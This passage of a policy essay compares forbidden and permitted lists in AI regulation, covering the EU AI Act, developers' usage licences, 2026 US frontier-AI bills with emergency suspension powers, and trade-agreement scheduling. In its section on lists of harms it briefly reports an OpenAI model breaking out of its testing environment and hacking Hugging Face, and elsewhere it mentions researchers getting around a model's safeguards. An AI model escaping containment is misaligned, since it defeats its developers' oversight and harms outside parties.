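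The EU's AI Act is the leading example of a law in force that lists what it restricts and leaves most other uses unrestricted. Its two main lists of uses are in Article 5 and Annex III.

When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, Article 5 banned eight practices outright, including manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm, scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and building face recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. *Chapter II*, a page from an independent guide to the Act, now lists ten. It adds that no assessment, paperwork or consent can make a banned practice lawful, and that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

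The bans are narrower than their titles suggest. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban doesn't cover a shop that reads its customers' moods, although the shop's system would count as high-risk. The police may not use AI to predict from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, but they may use it to support a human judgement based on facts connected with a crime.

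Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices can also be high-risk, under separate provisions. A company may sell a high-risk system if it meets requirements such as managing the risks, using suitable data, keeping records and providing for human oversight. For most Annex III uses the company checks its own compliance, so Annex III is not a list of uses that need a permit.

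A system in one of Annex III's eight areas may also be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. Software that converts CVs into a standard format would probably be exempt, while software that ranks the applicants would not.

Nearly everything else is free of special duties, apart from transparency rules, such as telling people they are talking to a machine, and the separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. Texas's AI law is even closer to a pure forbidden list, since it bans a few uses and has no high-risk category.

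When it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission expected between 5% and 15% of AI systems to be high-risk, which would leave most systems free of the rules for that category. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, the appliedAI Institute (2023) tried to classify 106 AI systems used in businesses under the draft. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it couldn't classify the other 40%.

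That 40% counts against the claim that a forbidden list tells companies where they stand. The share is probably lower now, because the final Act has exemptions that the draft lacked and the Commission has since written guidance. But the length of that guidance suggests the list is still hard to interpret. In February 2025 the Commission took about 140 pages to explain Article 5, which fits on two or three. A company selling a spelling checker can ignore the guidance, but one selling software for human resources departments will want a lawyer, as it would under a permitted list.

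### The lists developers write themselves

AI companies have mostly chosen forbidden lists for their own products, with no law requiring them to. Meta's first Llama model, an early exception, shows why. Meta released it in February 2023 for non-commercial research only, which amounts to a permitted list with a single entry, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. For the next version, Meta allowed most uses, including commercial ones, and listed the prohibited ones.

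Such lists were already spreading through copyright licences that developers call responsible AI licences, which a group of researchers first proposed in 2018. These licences let anyone use a model except for purposes named in "behavioural-use clauses". For example, the licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, forbids using it to give medical advice or to make fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights. Anyone who passes on the model or an adapted version must pass on the restrictions too.

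In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) studied how widely licences that list forbidden uses had been adopted. They interviewed people about why they had chosen these licences, grouped the clauses by similarity and counted the public repositories that used them. By the end of 2023, about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such a licence. They wanted developers to standardise the clauses but leave room for special restrictions in fields like medicine, because a different list for every model confuses users.

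The figure measures how widely the licences were adopted, not whether people obeyed them. Many of the 40,000 were probably adaptations of a few popular models, and the people who made the adaptations had no choice about the licence. Later work suggests that developers often omit the restrictions when they reuse a model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited the licences of 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a project used a model, the project's own licence was permissive and left out the model's restrictive clauses. Some of those developers may never have read the original licence.

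Usage policies vary just as much. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 different restrictions. The companies alone decided what was acceptable, and they rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for violations and close accounts, and OpenAI has published reports on accounts it closed for hacking and propaganda. But companies can do very little to enforce their rules once they have published a model's weights.

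These private lists are good evidence that someone can write a workable forbidden list for a general-purpose model, which nobody has managed with a permitted list. But they give little reason to think that the list will stop anyone. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used one of Meta's Llama models to build a military intelligence tool, although Meta's policy prohibited military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no practical way to prevent it. A few days later Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

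## The case for licensing developers and capabilities instead of uses

Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance, so supporters of the third position want the law to cover developers instead of uses, selecting them by the scale of their models or by what the models can do in tests. Some versions add a general duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming other people, which doctors and car makers already have. A developer with this duty couldn't excuse itself by saying that nobody had listed the use that caused harm.

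Under this approach, nobody would have to decide whether signing contracts is a permitted use of AI agents. The developer of the underlying model would have to test it and control its dangers, and a business whose agent signed a bad contract would have to rely on ordinary contract law.

### Rules, standards and unforeseen cases

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. Under a rule against driving faster than 55 miles per hour, officials have chosen the safe speed in advance. Under a standard against driving at an excessive speed, a court decides what speed was safe after the police stop a driver. A rule takes more work to write because someone has to study the road first, while a standard takes more work to use because every driver has to guess what a court would think.

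Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends largely on how often the same situation comes up. If a rule costs R to write and a standard costs S, and each case costs a under the rule and b under the standard, the rule becomes cheaper after (R − S)/(b − a) cases. To use invented figures, suppose a rule costs $2 million more to write but saves $10,000 in legal advice and argument each time it applies. It pays for itself after 200 cases. Thousands of employers use similar software to rank job applicants, so a rule about hiring software would reach that number quickly. Only a few companies train frontier models, and each model differs from the last, so a detailed rule about one of them might be out of date before it had applied ten times. This reasoning favors a standard for frontier developers and a list for common uses.

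Someone still has to apply the standard. Katharina Pistor and Chenggang Xu (2003) argue in *Incomplete Law* that no law can settle every future case, so legislatures have to choose who decides the cases they didn't foresee. Courts usually wait for an injured person to sue, but a regulator can investigate earlier, stop a harmful activity and write new rules.

Pistor and Xu apply the idea to financial markets, where people keep inventing new ways to mislead investors. In the English case *Derry v Peek* (1889), an investor had bought shares in a tramway company whose prospectus wrongly claimed a right to use steam power. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found the directors not liable for deceit because they had honestly believed the claim. Parliament changed the law the next year, too late to help the investor. An official who checked the prospectus before the sale might have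 caught the mistake.

On this theory, a regulator is worthwhile where the harm could be large and officials can tell in advance what sort of conduct causes it. Frontier AI could do enormous harm, which is a good reason not to leave everything to the courts. But officials don't yet reliably know which training methods lead to disaster or which test results predict it, so a regulator could easily stop the wrong models.

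### From licences to emergency powers

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that he favoured creating an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave the idea its fullest early treatment in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to stop people misusing a released model, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and a means of enforcement, with licences as one of the stronger options. The standards would include risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny, and monitoring after release.

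In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The framework also covered models used in high-risk situations such as face recognition, so it included a list of uses from the start.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have given developers of very large, expensive models a duty to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. This is a fair criticism of the whole third position, because a small model that wrongly denies people welfare benefits does real damage but would never reach the threshold.

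A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. As Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Zooming in on AI*, the law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. These developers don't need approval to release a model. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws that also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

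Hawley and Blumenthal went further in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers above a compute threshold to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, as Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Most of the federal proposals that followed in 2026 would instead let developers proceed under supervision without prior permission, and give the government some means of stopping a dangerous model. The main exception is the plan for a Department of Artificial Intelligence that would issue permits.

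### What brings a developer under the 2026 bills

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a House discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, came out in June 2026. It set the threshold for large frontier developers at $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These developers would have to publish a safety framework or face fines of up to $1 million a day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's other main frontier provisions as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification.

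In July the same two representatives introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House as H.R. 9925. It classifies developers by both compute and money. Anyone who starts training a model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A large developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a very large developer, these thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

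A developer must pass both money tests to enter the large tier, so a laboratory could spend $20 billion on research, sell nothing and stay out of it. The bill also lets the responsible official raise the thresholds but not lower them. As training gets more efficient, developers can reach the same ability with less compute, so a dangerous model could fall below a threshold.

The Senate negotiators' draft would instead apply to models with the most advanced capabilities and require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. The negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. In a fourth approach, the AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the federal cybersecurity agency decide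 which companies and models to cover, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act mostly requires notices. A frontier developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks before or when it releases the model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Very large ones must hire an independent verification organisation to assess them continuously, with access to their unredacted records. The bill requires licences only for these verifiers.

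The verifier has to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test relies almost entirely on the verifier's judgment instead of fixed rules. Under it, a model likely to cure diseases could pass with a higher chance of disaster than one that only writes advertisements.

### Whether the government can stop a model

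Suppose a verifier concludes that a new model is about to let people shut down a power grid. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that the verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then order the developer to suspend the model. Normally the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary may issue the order immediately if the danger is too close to allow for that.

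Under the FRONTIER Act, this provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully can mean up to ten years in prison. The order may cover the whole model or only particular uses of it, so in an emergency the Secretary could write a short list of forbidden uses for one model.

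Unlike delay over a permit, delay here favours the developer, because an order that officials neglect lapses and the model comes back.

The FRONTIER Act would also limit powers the government already uses. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, as Roll Call reported. The bill would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still argue that they were acting on other grounds.

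The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress is narrower. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the government would have to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model, and that evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

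In November the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which describes a planned SAFE AI Act. The act would include safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, and would allow emergency action against models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

| Proposal (2026) | Power to stop a model | Effect on state frontier laws | Latest known step |
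|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Not among its main frontier provisions | Overrides them for three years | Discussion draft; sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Emergency order by the Secretary of Commerce | Overrides duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Before the House; sponsors proposed changes in November |
| Senate draft, September | Yes, with a challenge in federal court; extent unsettled | Overrides them | No text by mid-September |
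| Anthropic's bill, October | Only after convincing a court | Overrides some; Anthropic promised new wording | Private draft, leaked |
| SAFE AI Act, November | Emergency power | Keeps them, above a federal minimum | Outline; text to follow |

Congress had passed none of these by early December 2026. The records differ on how far the FRONTIER Act got. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as in committee, with no action after 23 July. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) described one of the 11 in terms that sound like the FRONTIER Act, a bill imposing transparency, incident-reporting and audit duties on developers of advanced AI. None of the 11 had reached the House floor. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

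### The fight over state laws

Much of the opposition to these bills concerns their effect on state law. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because of the override. State laws on companion chatbots, among others, would have survived, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

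The FRONTIER Act has a narrower override, which Trahan's office says is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. The federal government would supervise developers, while states could still regulate how people use AI and keep writing lists of uses. This would at least answer Newsom's objection about small models in sensitive jobs. But the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* pointed out that the bill also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. Without them, an employee could be fired for reporting a danger through the bill's own channel.

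In September, ARI and other groups asked the Senate to set a federal minimum that states could exceed. The SAFE AI outline does so, and Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk-management blog, reports that the November changes to the FRONTIER Act also include a federal minimum.

### The EU's threshold

The EU's AI Act already supervises developers by scale. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which the law defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with these capabilities belongs to the systemic-risk class. The Act lets providers contest the classification because compute is only a proxy for capabilities.

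Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold by June 2025. That threshold is ten times lower than the American one, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall into the EU's class but outside the FRONTIER Act. Its provider would have to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

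### Lists of harms

Licensing developers and capabilities does away with lists of uses, and supporters like it partly because it seems to avoid lists altogether. But a law against catastrophic risk still has to define "catastrophic", and legislators have done that with lists too.

Under SB 53, which is typical, a risk counts only if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do so in one of the ways the law lists: giving expert help with weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

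The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same definition, and some very bad outcomes fall outside it. If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides in 200 different homes, the deaths would not be a single incident. The bill also excludes falls in share value, so a model that caused a stock market crash might not qualify however much money people lost.

The event that most alarmed lawmakers in 2026 is also a hard case. In July, an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had to report this as a loss of control, but the Secretary could have suspended the model only after finding a present or impending risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The November changes would add penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI.

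A list of harms still covers new methods better than a list of uses does, but it can miss new kinds of harm. If someone finds a new way of getting a model to help make a pathogen, SB 53 covers it without amendment, because the drafters only had to think of the weapon.

The EU leaves more room for that. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025 after heavy lobbying over its contents, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

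- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. The European list would cover a model that manipulated voters on a large scale, but California's would cover it only if the manipulation led to one of the listed disasters.

Some Americans want a more detailed list. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, as they already do with nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens, and set safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This would give developers much clearer instructions than a duty of care, but someone would have to keep adding hazards, as with ARI's five risk domains. CSIS's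 *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that seemingly small disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

### Mixed designs

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, combined the approaches in a model bill in 2024. The bill graded AI systems by level of concern, based on compute and test performance, and would have required permits for the more dangerous ones. It also listed systems unlikely to pose a major security risk, such as self-driving cars, fraud detection and weather forecasting, whose developers could get a fast exemption by filling in a short form.

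This puts a short list of permitted systems inside a law about capabilities. The regulator doesn't have to spend months reviewing a weather model just because it needed a lot of computing power, and a system missing from the list gets the ordinary review instead of being automatically illegal.

The exemption works for a model that can only forecast the weather. But a bank might build its fraud detector on a general-purpose model that keeps all its other abilities. The regulator would then have to exempt the detector without exempting the model underneath, much as the FDA plans to treat medical products that share a foundation model.

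### Uncertainty for developers

Developers can reasonably complain that a standard doesn't specify what they must do. A duty to prevent catastrophic risks doesn't specify how many tests are enough, and a company might learn that it did too little only when a court fines it or the government suspends its model. Bureau of AI similarly objects that emergency powers lack measurable thresholds, both in California's proposed authority to order shutdowns in an "emergency" and in the SAFE AI outline's "serious and immediate danger." Whoever holds these powers will have to interpret the words under pressure.

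The vagueness of a standard like "reasonable care" is less serious here than it would be elsewhere because so few companies are involved. Unlike a shopkeeper, a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can hire a lawyer to predict what the standard means, and it can also call the regulator. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, described its targets as a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An exact rule would also share the weakness of the FDA's evidence requirements, since developers would do what it required and little more.

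Safety groups also worry about vagueness, but because it lets developers interpret the standard first. SB 53 has developers write their own frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act has them choose their own risk thresholds, although a verifier checks the largest developers. ARI and its allies told the Senate that government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by requiring an official to write minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. If those requirements become specific enough to satisfy either the developers or their critics, they will probably include a list of dangerous capabilities to test for.

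## What trade agreements show about the choice of list

Even supporters of licensing developers end up writing lists, so it matters whether one kind of list tends to permit more than the other. AI law is too new to provide much evidence, but trade law has a longer record. Since the mid-1990s, governments have used both kinds of list to specify how far they open service industries, such as banking and telecommunications, to foreign companies, and economists have counted the results.

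### One sector scheduled both ways

The World Trade Organization's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in force since 1995, uses permitted lists. Each member writes a schedule naming the service sectors it opens, usually from a standard classification of about 155 subsectors. For each sector, it can make two promises. Market access is a promise not to impose limits such as caps on the number of suppliers or on foreign ownership. National treatment is a promise to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones. Members make each promise separately for each of four ways of supplying a service, so a full schedule has 155 × 2 × 4 = 1,240 cells.

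Suppose an imaginary country wants to open private tutoring. Its law lets foreigners teach by video from abroad but allows them to own only 60% of a tutoring company. The education ministry also wants to stay free to restrict coaching for state examinations later. Under the GATS, the country would name the sector as "private tutoring, except coaching for state examinations" and fill in its cells:

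| How the service reaches the customer | Limits on market access | Limits on national treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons by video from abroad | None | None |
| Pupils travel to the tutor's country | None | None |
| A foreign company opens a tutoring centre | Foreign ownership up to 60% | None |
| Foreign tutors come in person | Unbound | Unbound |

"None" means no limits, and "unbound" means the country promises nothing. The GATS is therefore a permitted list only in its choice of sectors. Within a listed sector, it works like a forbidden list because the country must write down the limits it wants to keep.

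The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994 pioneered the opposite method. Every sector is open unless a country enters a reservation in one of two annexes. The first annex lists existing restrictions, which the country usually may not tighten later. The second lists sectors or policies where the country wants to remain free to adopt new restrictions. The imaginary country would put its 60% ownership cap in the first annex, citing the section of the law that imposes it, and examination coaching in the second. It wouldn't mention video lessons, because they are open by default. Tutors who travel would usually come under a separate chapter.

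Foreign tutoring companies get much the same terms either way. But if the officials forget to list tutoring at all, the country with a GATS schedule has promised nothing and can close the sector whenever it likes. The country with a forbidden list has opened the whole sector, including examination coaching, and its ownership cap now breaches the agreement.

The entries also differ in how closely they follow the law. In a GATS schedule, a government could promise foreigners only 49% of a tutoring company when the law already allows 60%, which would leave it room to tighten the law later. Under a forbidden list, an entry in the first annex has to describe an existing restriction, so a government that wants the same room has to ask for it openly in the second annex.

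### The gap between the two kinds of agreement

Countries promise more in trade agreements that use forbidden lists. *Services Liberalization in the New Generation of Preferential Trade Agreements (PTAs)* (Roy, Marchetti and Lim, 2006) compares what 29 WTO members promised in 28 agreements concluded since 2000 with what the same governments had promised under the GATS or offered in the WTO's Doha Round. Its more than 30,000 observations cover cross-border supply and local branches, which together make up over 80% of world services trade. It leaves out services that nobody can supply from abroad, such as cleaning buildings. A forbidden list opens these by default, but the promise is worthless, so counting them would make forbidden lists look more open than they are.

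They found that forbidden-list agreements contained a larger share of new and improved promises than permitted-list ones. The Dominican Republic, for instance, had made or offered cross-border promises in 26% of subsectors at the WTO, and its forbidden-list agreement with the United States raised that to 89%. Malaysia had no cross-border promises in 61% of subsectors, and its permitted-list agreement with Japan barely changed that. The journal version (2007) widened the sample to 36 members and 32 agreements, and again found that trade agreements tended to go well beyond offers at the WTO.

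Adlung and Mamdouh (2013), who both worked in the WTO's secretariat, compared the two kinds of list in *How to Design Trade Agreements in Services*. They started from OECD data on 56 agreements, kept the 40 that used one kind of list consistently, and counted how many of the possible promises were better or worse than the countries' GATS schedules.

| Average per agreement | 19 permitted-list agreements | 21 forbidden-list agreements |
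|---|---|---|
| Market access promises better than the GATS | 26.6% | 57.9% |
| National treatment promises better than the GATS | 21.9% | 62.2% |
| Market access promises worse than the GATS | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| National treatment promises worse than the GATS | 3.5% | 4.7% |

The two groups overlap, despite the gap between their averages. The European Community's permitted-list agreement with Chile improved on 44.3% of market access promises, more than Chile's forbidden-list agreements with Australia (38.5%) or Panama (42.0%). Two permitted-list agreements, both with Mexico, score about 1% because their services promises covered only finance. Without them, the permitted-list average rises to nearly 30%. But the forbidden-list group also has an outlier, the agreement between Mexico and Nicaragua. Without all three, the gap between the averages is still about 31 percentage points.

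Researchers disagree about which list some agreements use. Adlung and Mamdouh put the agreement between South Korea and Singapore in the permitted-list group, where it has the highest score. Roy and colleagues class it as a forbidden-list agreement, and moving it to that group would widen the gap between the two groups' scores by about two points.

### The selection problem

Even a gap this large doesn't establish that forbidden lists permit more, because governments choose their lists, and those that already want to open their markets have less to fear from a forbidden list. Suppose eager governments would open 60% of their service sectors whichever list they used, and wary governments would open 30%. If the eager ones always picked forbidden lists and the wary ones always picked permitted lists, a researcher would find a gap of 30 percentage points even though the lists had no effect.

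The role of the United States makes it harder to isolate the effect of the list itself. The United States almost always insists on a forbidden list, and its partners will give up a lot for better access to its huge market. Roy and colleagues attributed the stronger results of forbidden lists "in good part" to American involvement.

Roy (2011), in *Services Commitments in Preferential Trade Agreements*, extended the data to 53 WTO members and 67 agreements and showed how much a country's promises depend on its partner. Roy scored each promise from 0 for nothing to 1 for full openness. A partial promise gets 0.5, and each time the country improves it in another agreement, the score moves halfway to 1. A country that raises its cap on foreign ownership from 49% to 51% scores 0.75, and if it later goes to 60% it scores 0.875. Because the size of an improvement doesn't affect the score, the index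 is poor at comparing countries with each other, but it is better at comparing one country's agreements. Singapore, Chile and South Korea promised quite different amounts to different partners, and tended to promise more to larger trading powers. The United States promised much the same to every partner except Jordan, whose agreement followed the GATS model.

The countries also started with different levels of commitment. Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, all in the forbidden-list group, had listed only 17 to 29 subsectors under the GATS, while Iceland, Norway and Switzerland, all in the permitted-list group, had listed 111 to 115. The Central American countries therefore had far more room to improve. Adlung and Mamdouh point out that this alone would produce part of the gap between the groups, since their table measures improvement on the GATS and not how open each country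 ended up.

One way around the problem is to look at countries that have signed both kinds of agreement. Singapore used permitted lists with India, Japan, New Zealand and a group of four European countries including Norway and Switzerland, and forbidden lists with the United States, Australia and South Korea. Roy and colleagues found that Singapore generally promised more in the three forbidden-list agreements. Australia also promised more in its forbidden-list agreements, while its permitted-list agreement with Thailand mostly repeated its existing GATS promises.

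This comparison keeps the country the same but not the partner, and Australia may have promised Thailand little because Thailand offered little in return. China's agreements with Hong Kong and Macao also show that a permitted list can open markets when a government wants it to. They appear to have created real opportunities in construction, film and professional services. The list itself probably has some effect, but the effect is likely a good deal smaller than 31 points, and we can't tell from these studies how much smaller.

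### Political will or the method

Adlung and Mamdouh argue that the choice of list has little or no effect, and that what matters is how much governments want to open their markets. Their best evidence comes from countries that joined the WTO late and had to negotiate their entry. Moldova, using a permitted list, made promises in 147 of about 155 service subsectors, compared with 110 for the United States and 115 for the European Union. In more than 110 of those 147, apart from a minor limit on owning land, it promised full openness for every way of supplying the service except sending people to provide it. Adlung and Mamdouh doubt that any other kind of agreement has produced as much.

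The choice of list is a matter of bookkeeping, because a GATS schedule can be written in either form. The usual form names each open sector. An illustrative schedule in the other form covers all services in the standard classification "except the following", and lists legal services, accounting and film production, among others. Nothing in the GATS prevents a country from using the second form. Governments can also add features that people associate with forbidden lists to a permitted list. About 30 WTO members, for example, have accepted rules requiring them to let foreign banks and insurers already established in their territory offer any new financial service.

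A forbidden list can also open much less than it seems to. The United States used forbidden lists in its agreements with Bahrain, Chile, Morocco and Singapore, but reserved the right to adopt, in every sector, any market access restriction that its GATS schedule would allow. That schedule is a permitted list, so the agreements required no more market access from the United States than its permitted list already did.

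Adlung and Mamdouh were answering a 2012 Peterson Institute paper in which Gary Hufbauer, Bradford Jensen and Sherry Stephenson called the GATS method flawed. The three expected a forbidden list to make governments defend every exception, whereas under a permitted list a government treats every sector it adds as a concession and wants something in return. They also valued the transparency of a forbidden list, since a country must write down each restriction it keeps.

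Dee (2015), in *Monitoring the Implementation of Services Trade Reform towards an ASEAN Economic Community*, gives another reason to expect the choice of list to matter. ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, had held eight rounds of talks on services using permitted lists, and its members still promised less than they already allowed in practice. Dee thought a forbidden list might be the "game changer" because it would require a major review of policy. Officials writing one have to find every restriction in force and decide whether to keep it, whereas a permitted list lets them leave out an awkward sector.

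More recent work falls between these positions. Zhang and Sasanabanchakul (2022) surveyed 187 agreements in *Means of liberalization and beyond* and concluded that, in theory, either list can achieve a high level of openness if governments are willing. But they didn't consider the list a stand-alone technique, because each type of list usually comes with different legal obligations, bargaining and consultation inside the government. Fink and Molinuevo (2008) reviewed 25 agreements in *East Asian Free Trade Agreements in Services* and likewise thought that design choices such as the method of scheduling affect how far an agreement opens markets and makes policy transparent and credible.

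Both sides accept that a forbidden list can open a sector by mistake. Services fall under many ministries, some of which may never have expected a trade agreement to affect them. If nobody consults the ministry responsible for tutoring, tutoring is left off the list and ends up open. Adlung and Mamdouh don't think this favors either method.

Governments have fought over the choice of list in several negotiations, which would be odd if it were only a matter of format. Governments wary of a forbidden list may dislike the extra work or fear making mistakes in it, but they may also believe it would commit them to more than they want. That belief deserves some weight, because they know their own ministries better than economists do.

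### How much the lists reveal

The case for transparency is stronger than the case for openness. A reader of the first annex can usually see which restrictions a country applies and which laws impose them. A GATS schedule doesn't show whether a limit reflects the law or is only a precaution, and it gives no information about sectors the country left out.

But transparency doesn't come automatically. Under NAFTA, Canada's provinces could keep their existing restrictions without listing them, and Canada first listed them in its agreement with the EU, which took effect provisionally in 2017. The investment chapter of China's 2015 agreement with Australia similarly let China keep its existing restrictions without describing them. Some entries are also so broad that a reader learns very little from them. And a government with a permitted list can publish its restrictions separately. A 2019 agreement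 between Japan and ASEAN's members requires all of them to do this, in lists that aren't legally binding.

### Promises and practice

All these studies count what countries promise, which can differ greatly from what they permit. Adlung and Mamdouh cite an estimate that the promises in GATS schedules were about 2.3 times as restrictive as the rules countries applied. Carrying out every offer made in the Doha Round would have lowered that figure only to 1.9. Foreign companies were therefore doing plenty of business in sectors where the host country had promised them nothing.

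Trade negotiators call this difference "binding overhang" or "water". Some of it is a deliberate margin, like the 49% promise in the tutoring example. Some exists only because most GATS schedules date from the 1990s, and many countries have opened their markets since without revising them.

Forbidden lists leave a smaller gap between what a country promises and what it already allows, because their first annex starts from existing law. Much of their apparent advantage therefore comes from recording openness that already existed. Services agreements rarely open closed markets. Companies still benefit, since a promise makes it harder for the government to restrict access later, but a forbidden list that doubles a country's promises might not change what any foreign company is allowed to do there that year.

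### Why countries keep the list they began with

In *Hubs of Governance*, Kim and Manger (2016) studied how the two kinds of list spread through trade agreements in the Asia-Pacific. They modeled countries as points in a network and agreements as links, then simulated the network's growth to test whether earlier choices influenced later ones. They found strong path dependence, meaning a country's first choice of list made it more likely to choose the same kind again.

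Their explanation is that a country preparing its first forbidden list has to search its laws for restrictions, which may take many officials a long time. For the next agreement, it can update the list it already has. A country used to permitted lists has never made that search, so it can more easily conclude an agreement with a partner that also uses permitted lists.

If countries often reuse a list out of habit, their choice today is weaker evidence of how open they want to be than their first choice was. But that first choice may still have reflected how open they wanted to be, so habit doesn't remove the selection problem from the comparison.

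The finding suggests that the first AI licensing law may matter more than its drafters expect. Once a regulator has hired staff to approve uses one by one, and companies have built departments to deal with them, switching to a list of forbidden uses would mean redoing much of that work.

### Mixed lists and planned switches

Trade agreements with forbidden lists now outnumber those with permitted lists. The EU, which long favoured permitted lists, first used a forbidden list for services in its agreement with Canada. Negotiators also increasingly combine the two methods. In their 2015 agreement, Australia used a forbidden list for services and China used a permitted list. The 23 economies that began negotiating a separate services agreement in 2013 planned to use a forbidden list for national treatment and a permitted list for market access, but they suspended the talks in 2016.

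The largest experiment is the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which joins 15 Asia-Pacific countries, including China, Japan and Australia, and has been in force since January 2022. *Services Trade Governance in the Digital Economy* (Kyvik Nordas, 2021) describes RCEP as mixed. The members couldn't agree on one method for services, so each chose its own. Seven listed what is forbidden, while the other eight, including China, Thailand, Viet Nam and New Zealand, listed what is permitted but had to agree to switch to listing what is forbidden.

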